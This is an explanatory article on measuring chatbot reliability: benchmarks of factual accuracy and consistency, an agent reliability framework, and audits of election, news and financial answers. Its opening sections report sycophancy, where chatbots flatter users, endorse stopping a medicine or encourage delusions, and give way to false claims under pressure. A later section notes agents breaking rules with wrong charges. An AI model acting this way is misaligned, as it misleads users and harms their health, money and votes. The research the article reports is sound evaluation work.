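A thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading a reply. A user pleased to be told that stopping a medicine was brave can click the button long before learning whether stopping was safe. Raters who work for a developer at least have no personal stake in the answer. The episode is strong evidence that changing a chatbot's rewards can quickly make it more sycophantic, but it also shows that the older rewards, which presumably included human ratings too, had been limiting the problem.

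People don't always like flattery. In a randomised study in 2024, María Victoria Carro found that participants trusted a sycophantic assistant less. Flattery probably works best when the user doesn't recognise it, and a user who knows the right answer will recognise it more easily.

Developers now measure sycophancy before they release a model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google reported a reduction in sycophancy for Gemini 3. These results come from the companies that sell the models, but tests by others also show that chatbots often contradict falsehoods. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. But in BrokenMath, a test of false mathematical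 claims, even the best model went along with the claim in 29% of cases.

Making a chatbot more accurate would not remove all of the harm. In 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Washington used a mathematical model to show that a sufficiently sycophantic assistant could draw even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. Neither preventing the assistant from hallucinating nor warning the user eliminated the effect. One reason is that an assistant can mislead with true statements if it mentions only those that support what the user already thinks.

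### Yielding under pressure

Most of these tests use a single question or a short exchange, but a user who disagrees with a chatbot may argue for much longer. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that researchers at the university tested seven models in long conversations that contained repeated false statements or increasingly argumentative prompts. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models have since replaced all three.

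GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models did worse on obscure topics, which the researchers take as a sign that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so a user's impression would depend on when the conversation stopped.

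DeepSeek ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret its replies, so its ranking is weak evidence of how easily it can be persuaded. Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, argues that the same weaknesses have remained unfixed over the three years of the study, but a test of these older models can't establish that the models people use now still have them.

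Newer comparisons still find large differences between chatbots. In Stuff (2026), one of the researchers describes a test that pressed chatbots to accept falsehoods about films and novels. Claude resisted best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researchers don't know why the chatbots differ. Films and novels suit this test because anyone can check whether a scene exists, but resistance there may not carry over to health advice, where the evidence is often uncertain and the user may know something the chatbot doesn't.

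Four of the models in the Arizona study corrected all their errors when they got a second chance. A model that changed its answer after every challenge would have the same perfect record, but it would also abandon all of its right answers, so a fair test has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones. The same problem affects SycEval, a 2025 test that reported sycophancy in 58% of cases, because that figure includes cases where the user's pressure moved the model towards the right answer.

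Training a chatbot only to hold its ground would make it resist users even when they are right. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), from the Singapore research agency A*STAR, describes the agency's method of training a model on a balance of arguments that should change its answer and misleading arguments that should not. Labelling the examples is difficult because somebody has to know which side of each argument is right.

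## Testing accuracy, abstention and consistency on questions with known answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models to compare their results. In a factual benchmark, the tasks are questions whose answers the researchers already know, which makes scoring much easier. Even then, which of two models scores higher can depend on how the researchers score abstentions and whether they ask each question more than once.

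### How researchers build a factual benchmark

Researchers start from sources they trust, such as textbooks, statutes or official registers, and write questions that each have only one right answer, which should be short. For example, "In what year did the Severn Bridge open to traffic?" is a better question than "What year does the Severn Bridge date from?", because the second could refer to 1961, when construction began, or 1966, when the bridge opened. Researchers often drop questions that nearly every model gets right, since these don't help them tell which model is better.

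A grader model usually compares each reply with the reference answer. When the correct year is 1966, it should accept "1966" and "September 1966", reject "1967", mark "the 1960s" as partly right and record "I don't know" as an abstention. Grader models can be biased when they choose between two replies, but grading against a reference answer is easier because the prompt contains the right answer.

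A model may have learned the questions and answers of any benchmark that is online. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, therefore keeps an extra set of questions private for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. It periodically uses them to check whether models are too closely fitted to the public ones.

The reference answers can also be wrong, and a model that is rightly confident in a correct answer then looks overconfident. In τ-bench, a model acts as a customer service agent, for example for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. They found that models looked much better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50.

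A test with more questions also gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 79% right on 100 questions, a different choice of questions could easily have moved that figure by eight percentage points either way. With 6,000 questions, the margin is about one point.

### Four scores for the same replies

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 45.

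| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 60/100 = 60% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 30/40 = 75% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 60 − 30 = 30 | 50 − 5 = 45 |

Model A is more accurate but does worse on every other measure. Its developer could truthfully advertise it as the more accurate model, even though it gives six times as many wrong answers.

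A "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows the denominator. Model A gave false answers to 30% of all the questions, 33% of the 90 it attempted, and 75% of those it either got wrong or declined to answer. The 33% figure is the most useful for someone who has just received an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. For model B, the same three rates are 5%, 9% and 10%.

Under the version that gives 75%, a model's rate can rise when the model improves. If A learns the answers to eight of the ten questions on which it abstained, it gets 68 right and 30 wrong and abstains on two. Its rate rises to 30/32, or 94%, although its users see no more false answers. This version also compares models on different questions, because each model's denominator contains only the questions it failed to answer correctly.

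Subtracting wrong answers from right ones avoids this problem, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer loses L points, A scores 60 − 30L and B scores 50 − 5L, so they tie when L is 0.4. Model A is the better choice only when L is lower than that, as it might be in a pub quiz.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a factual benchmark that uses several of these scores. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version as 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

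Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures accuracy in the usual way. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for abstentions. A model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. Model A would have a hallucination rate of 75% and a net score of 30.

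Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, currently leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave partial answers or abstained on about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or about 57%, though it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. So when the most accurate model fails to give the right answer, it still seems to give a wrong one more often than not, but it fails on only about a fifth of the questions.

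Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Its net score can't be above 64, the third-highest score on the list, so its accuracy can't be above about 66%. A user who can easily check answers may prefer Fable, which answers more questions. A model with a lower hallucination rate may be a better choice where errors do more harm. If each wrong answer were penalised by three points, Fable's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% could score higher with an accuracy of only 50%.

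A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has a rate of 8%, the next lowest after two Gemini 4 models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate of all, at 1%. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero.

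In November 2025, when the benchmark was new, most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a positive net score. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Before Gemini 3 Pro joined the list, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

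The highest accuracy rose from 56% in March 2026 to 57% in April, and has since reached 79%. The lowest hallucination rate was 17% in April, according to Artificial Analysis, and is now 4%. The leading models scored just above zero a year ago and now score well above it, but they differ widely in how readily they abstain. Fable's estimated hallucination rate is about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's.

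The rise in accuracy is probably larger than these figures suggest, because version 1.1, released in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. The change should have had less effect on hallucination rates, because they are calculated only over the questions that a model doesn't get right.

Memorised answers don't seem to explain the progress. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. At the launch of version 1.1, the average score across 86 models was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If the models had memorised the published answers, they should have scored higher on the public questions.

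Artificial Analysis also uses these scores in a more general ranking, its Intelligence Index. Kalai and colleagues had found that most influential tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, but this index now gives some. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate" makes up 5%. If that rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, model A would earn 6 + 1.25 = 7.25 points and model B 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. The more cautious model would score higher even though accuracy has twice the weight. A model that abstained on every question would still get 5 points, so it is useful to look at the separate scores as well.

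### Getting easy questions right every time

A single attempt at each question doesn't show whether a model would get it right again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested this at Google DeepMind with tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

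The researchers collected simple chatbot mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new prompts that tested the same kinds of skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to fail. They then wrote three variations of each chosen prompt to make a family of four. The exam has 136 families, or 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image.

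Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains the strictest score. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers. Kelly and colleagues call this "family pass⁴". They also report "family pass@4", which requires only that the model succeed at least once. (The researchers sampled each prompt six times, presumably to get a better estimate of how often four attempts would all succeed.)

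Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 97% of the time and its attempts are independent. Its chance of getting the prompt right four times in a row is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

A whole family requires 16 right answers, so if every prompt in it were equally hard, the chance would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.61.

The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each solved every family at least once. They averaged 85.8% on the strict score, well above the 61% expected if errors were independent, so their errors were concentrated in certain families. The 88.5% figure is for four attempts and should not be compared with the strict score.

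OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and completed 92.4% of the families. If its errors had been independent and spread evenly, it would have completed about 70%. Developers can find concentrated errors by repeating their tests.

Astra failed about one in thirteen question families, each of which required 16 right answers. On a single attempt, it got about one prompt in 45 wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreads the first figure as the share of easy questions that the best model gets wrong on repeated tries.

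Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, the model would fail more than half of tasks once they reach 23 steps, since 0.97²³ is just under 0.5. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The exam's results suggest that errors are not independent, at least for short questions.

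Other models did much worse on the strict score. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5% of the families, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7%, and the weakest model completed 18.6%. Fable leads AA-Omniscience, so a model can evidently recall more facts than its competitors and still be less dependable at tasks such as counting mugs.

Even the weaker models solved nearly every family at least once, which Kelly and colleagues take as a measure of what the models can do. But guessing inflates this measure, since someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both lucky guesses and skills that a model applies unreliably.

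Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, including mistakes about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. The overall score may therefore not reflect how accurate a chatbot is on text-only work.

The exam is weaker evidence about how models compare with people. At least three of four human raters had to get each original prompt right, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, lower than that of the top models. People would also make a mistake somewhere in 16 answers, so the 85.8% doesn't show that the best models are less consistent than a person.

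The researchers kept only prompts that had already caused at least one model to fail, so the scores are not estimates of how often models get everyday questions wrong. To select the prompts, they used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. A prompt therefore had more chances to qualify through a weakness of Google's or Anthropic's models, which may have given OpenAI's newer models an advantage, though it is hard to tell how large. Because there are only 136 families, Astra's score also has a margin of four or five points either way, and a different set of families could change the order of models with similar scores.

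### The Princeton framework

Kelly and colleagues left out tools such as web search so that the results would reflect the model alone. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, studied agents that use tools. Besides checking whether the final result was right, they used twelve measures of four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Their measure of outcome consistency begins with p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. A result that is either success or failure has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

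1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The researchers calculate this for each task and take the average. For an agent that attempts a task ten times, the scores are:

| Successes in 10 runs | p | Consistency, (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails therefore gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds. The researchers designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from ability, since an agent that always fails at a certain task is at least predictable. But the score doesn't show how often an agent succeeds, so readers also need to know its accuracy.

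The formula also makes agents look more consistent than they are when each task is run only a few times. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success will sometimes succeed four or five times out of five by luck, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36. This affects every model, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for comparisons.

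Consistency also covers how an agent works. The researchers measured whether it took the same kinds of action on each run, whether the order was the same, and whether its costs were stable. Their example is an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would be hard to budget for even if both results were right.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when users rephrase their requests scores 70/90, or 0.78. The researchers tested rephrased instructions, tool failures such as timeouts, and changes in data format, such as a database returning dates in a new style.

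Predictability concerns the agent's confidence, which the researchers obtained by asking it to rate its own work after each task. They measured calibration and discrimination, which is how often the agent is more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. An agent that is 80% confident in everything and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone identify the failures. The Brier score combines both measures by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If a task fails, 90% confidence gives a squared difference of 0.81, and 60% confidence gives 0.36. The framework subtracts this average from 1 so that higher scores are better.

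The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to an account, and how serious the violations are. Minor violations count as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and severe ones as 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits severe violations in 2.5% of tasks gets the same score. A bank would be unlikely to consider the two equally safe, so the frequency and severity of violations are more useful as separate figures.

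### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

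The agents handled tool failures and changed data formats well but were more sensitive to how instructions were worded. This is a problem for customer service because customers phrase the same request differently, and a company has less control over their wording than over its own databases.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. A language model judged the violations, so the results on rule-breaking also depend on its accuracy.

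Overall reliability, which lagged behind accuracy, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

### How far the lag depends on the measures

The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and the choice of measures within each makes a difference. For example, the formula for outcome consistency can penalise progress. Suppose an old agent always succeeds at five of ten tasks and always fails at the other five. A new one still always succeeds at the first five and now succeeds at the others 80% of the time:

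| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Expected share of tasks with five successes in a row | 50% | 66% |

The new agent is at least as good at every task, yet its outcome consistency falls by almost a third. A strict score like the one in Humanity's First Exam would show an improvement. The Princeton measure shows only whether people can predict what the agent will do, and the new agent is less predictable on the tasks it has begun to learn. Anyone judging whether agents have become more useful should also look at how often they succeed repeatedly at the same task.

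Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it can't explain the whole lag. The order and type of an agent's actions make up another ninth, and its costs make up another. Those matter to an auditor or an accountant, but a customer who wants a refund doesn't care what order the agent opened the files in.

Resistance to tool failures and to changed formats makes up a further two ninths of the score. Most models are already close to the maximum on both, so this part has little room to rise. Harder disruptions might show more progress or more weakness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the disruptions that agents face in practice.

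Other choices favour newer models. Predictability, which makes up a third of the total score, depends partly on accuracy. An agent that gives every task the same well-calibrated confidence gets 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though it can't tell its successes from its failures in either case. Higher accuracy alone can therefore raise the reliability score of agents that already succeed more than half the time, which makes the small overall improvement more striking.

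The temperature settings may also have affected the trend. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting, so the researchers ran them at their developers' defaults. If those defaults involve more randomness, the comparison understated newer models' consistency relative to older ones. An earlier preprint contained an error in calculating outcome consistency. The researchers corrected it after readers pointed it out, so figures quoted from that preprint may be out of date.

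It is therefore reasonable to say that reliability has lagged behind accuracy on these measures, but the size of the lag is meaningful only in terms of them, because ten points of accuracy and ten points of a composite score are different quantities. The results for individual measures are firmer because they do not depend on how the composite is weighted. Agents often fail at tasks they have already solved, and many do worse when someone rewords an instruction. However, two benchmarks are a narrow basis for judging agents in general.

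A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so none of this would matter if models were accurate enough, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that they are still far from that point. Humanity's First Exam gives some support to the idea that high accuracy brings consistency, because the leading models' scores for repeated success were high on tasks they had almost mastered. It also shows that accuracy has to be very high, since a prompt with a 99% success rate still has about a 15% chance of at least one failure in 16 independent attempts.

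How reliable a tool needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers have widely adopted unreliable coding assistants because a person can review the code. An agent that issues refunds by itself has no such reviewer, so a 90% success rate may be unacceptable if nobody can predict which tasks will fail. Consistency can even be a drawback, as in a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time.

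## Auditing chatbots as the public uses them

Benchmarks test models on fixed questions, but most people use a model through a finished product. If someone asks a chatbot whether she can still register to vote, the answer may depend on a web search, the developer's instructions, her location and her earlier chats. It also has to reflect this year's rules. In an audit, researchers ask the product itself current questions, often in several languages and over several weeks, and check the answers against the facts at the time.

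*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) describes a survey of 5,273 people from the month before the US midterm elections. Fairly few people use chatbots for election information so far, but 8% of U.S. adults would still be about 20 million people.

Benchmarks have the advantage of size. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the British government's website, far more than human graders could mark by hand, and used them to compare 11 models. But nobody can write benchmark questions about events that haven't happened yet. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the fake pollster had already appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races. The nonprofit could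 find this because it had spent months asking seven AI products about such races.

### Full Fact's ten-week audit

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the first results of a long-running audit by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks, the charity's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. They marked by hand the answers to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

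How well chatbots appear to do depends largely on the questions they are asked. Earlier in 2026, the charity Full Fact ran a trial on fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in the trial. Full Fact (2026) found that some models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published articles about it. In the ten-week audit, no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind any of the sensitive civic questions. This doesn't show that chatbots improved over the summer, because the trial was designed to provoke errors, while many of the audit's questions were ordinary.

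Auditors also have to decide in advance what a right answer must contain, which is harder when the rules depend on where the user lives. Prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, for example, while many adults in England pay a charge for each one. If the reference answer said only that there is a charge, a grader would pass a reply that is wrong for millions of people. Full Fact found that several chatbots presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

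A reference answer also needs a date. Many British benefit rates change in April, so a reply that was right in March can be wrong a few weeks later. Chatbots in the audit sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current. People can lose money or rights because of such errors, which are hard to notice because the outdated figure was once correct and may still be on many websites.

Asking every day shows things that a single test would miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer on seven of the 70 days. If those days are scattered, the likely cause is randomness in the model or in its search results, and a user could get the wrong answer at any time. If they are the first seven days, the developer has probably updated the product, or a website has corrected its page. Someone who tested the chatbot once would have recorded it as simply right or wrong. (Repetition has its limits,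 though. Seventy answers to one question say nothing about other questions, so 22 questions remain a small sample of what people ask.)

The graders used five criteria. Factuality means that the claims are true, and timeliness means that they are current. Transparency means that the chatbot gives good sources and indicates uncertainty. Consistency means that it gives materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes. Civic responsibility means that it is balanced and avoids misinformation on democratic questions. An answer can do well on one criterion and badly on another, for example by giving the right figure with no source. Chatbots in the audit varied in how openly they attributed their claims, and one at one point failed to give a coherent answer.

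All this marking takes a lot of work. Daily questioning over ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot to the 22 questions alone.

Full Fact published its questions and reference answers, which lets a company challenge a verdict it thinks is unfair. But the company could also correct only those 22 answers and leave similar ones wrong. Auditors can limit this by adding new questions to each audit, and the charity plans more reports over the coming year. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) also argue for continuous monitoring, so that the public can understand and influence how these systems affect politics.

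### Voting rules in ten US states

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, audited election answers for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. In June 2026 they put 20 questions about each of ten states to six chatbots, in English and Spanish, which gave them 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were things a voter might want to know, such as how to vote by mail. The other five were leading questions built on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines.

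For the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to compile reference answers that included deadlines, exceptions and possible changes to the law. A language model flagged likely problems in each reply, then seven analysts graded the replies. Of the English replies, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 89% fully right and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%.

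The researchers conclude that 12% of the English answers, those that were outdated or wrong, could have seriously misled a voter. That figure may be too low, because their grading rules define an incomplete answer as one whose core is correct but which could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Many of the 16% of answers graded incomplete could also have done harm.

In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file has a few days after the election to fix it. A temporary law changed the limit from five business days to five calendar days for elections up to 2026. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit at least once. The old limit would have put the deadline for the November election on Tuesday the 10th instead of Sunday the 8th, so a voter who trusted the chatbot could have arrived two days too late.

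Chatbots' answers also depend on how directly people ask. Utah has voters write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained that a ballot could count without it. An audit with only direct questions would have missed these omissions, even though voters who have never heard of the number can't ask about it.

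In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. Omissions accounted for about two thirds of the drop, and outdated and wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. GPT-5.5 did best, at 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell to 38%. Stricter grading of Spanish could have produced the same pattern, so analysts made side-by-side comparisons of 300 answers from the pairs with the largest differences.

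The chatbots did much better with the leading questions. Of 300 answers in each language, they rejected the false claim in 91% of the English ones and 89% of the Spanish ones, and agreed with it in only 4 and 7 respectively. A language model graded these answers, and people checked about 30 of them (5%). Most of the claims were well known, and journalists had already debunked many of them. NewsGuard (2025) tested ten chatbots on false claims from the news and found that they repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Newer claims have fewer published rebuttals for a model to draw on, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests, but the tests also used different models.

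The ISD results probably overstate the error rate for the country as a whole because the researchers chose states with changing rules and a history of disputes. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models mean little.

### Claude, Copilot and the access route

Innovating for the Public Good ran a much larger audit before the same elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search box. People may tell a chatbot more about their own situation.

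In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave outdated or inaccurate answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Scores like these can depend on how an auditor's questions reach the model. A developer interface, or API, lets a program send questions straight to the model, and the program's author decides which instructions and tools to include. On a chatbot's own website, the company makes those choices and may add protections for particular subjects. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes one such addition, a link to a database of voting information maintained by the nonprofit Democracy Works.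 A question sent through the API might never reach that database. Anthropic announced the change in mid-October, so even the website could have given different answers at the beginning and end of the month.

Auditors have good reason to use APIs, because 150,000 questions are too many to type into a chat window. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models, with web search switched on. Meta offered no equivalent access, so the researchers typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, and they warn that those results are not directly comparable with the rest.

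Both audits found ChatGPT well ahead of Claude. The ISD researchers reached both companies' models through developer interfaces instead of the websites, so the access method can explain the gap in their results only if it lowers Claude's performance more than ChatGPT's.

Researchers could measure how much the choice of website or API affects accuracy by sending the same questions through both on the same days, several times each, and counting the errors. They would need a fairly large number of questions. If about a third of the answers were wrong and each got a separate set of 100 questions, a difference of up to 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The API results would be useful even if the website did better, because other companies build products on the API.

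Researchers who had tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces acknowledged in a 2024 Las Vegas Sun commentary that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. That year, AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reported that poor access to data had greatly restricted its study of chatbots other than Copilot. AlgorithmWatch's work led to better safeguards in Copilot's German answers. This is good for voters, but it also means that an audit's results can go out of date because the company acted on them.

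The States United Democracy Center came closer to ordinary use by having people ask the questions. It collected nearly 1,000 answers from users in six swing states, according to CyberScoop. The users tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI in Google Search, both in private browsing mode and on accounts with a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that accuracy improved but that answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. States United also found that fewer than half of the answers directed voters to their state's official election website. This design captures the answers people get from the products themselves, but it produced less than a hundredth as many answers as the audit by Innovating for the Public Good.

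### News and money

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, coordinated one of the largest international audits of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists at 22 media organisations graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sources, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%.

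The companies have since replaced the models in that study. For a newer audit, Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have been about bias or sources alone, and reasonable graders can disagree about those.

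The graders in this case were language models. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that the company adjusted them until they agreed with a consensus of human experts 86% of the time. As with any grader model, some of that agreement would occur by chance, especially if the experts failed most of the answers. The 36% figure is easier to trust because anyone can check a wrong date or number.

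Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, describes a September 2026 study in which 17 current models failed 57% of the time on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. The researchers ran every question five times. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% on the hardest questions.

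The study comes from Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to more than 750 financial advice firms. The company may gain customers if the public comes to see general chatbots as unsafe for financial questions. That is a reason to look closely at how Saturn defined a failure, though not to dismiss the figures.

An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This standard is very strict for long answers. If a question has six required points and a model includes each with 90% probability, it will fail 47% of the time even if it states nothing false. Omissions accounted for more than half of the failures in the study. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated guidance for 2.3% of failures, or about 1.3% of all answers. Randall does not break down the remaining 36% of failures, so the total share of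 answers with a false statement could be much higher than the roughly 4.8% in these two categories.

Strictness can be justified, since a saver who learns about a tax allowance but not its deadline may still lose the money. But "wrong most of the time" implies that most answers contained false statements, which the study doesn't show.

### What the error rates count

Most of these audits support more than one headline figure:

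| Audit | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Voting questions in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 29% incomplete, outdated or wrong | 12% outdated or wrong |
| Voting logistics (Gardner) | 14% outdated or wrong | 6% could mislead a voter |
| Election news (Bloomberg) | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% had a factual error |
| General news (EBU and BBC) | 45% had a significant problem | 20% had a major accuracy problem |
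| Personal finance (Randall) | 57% failed on at least one requirement | About 3.5% invented a rule |

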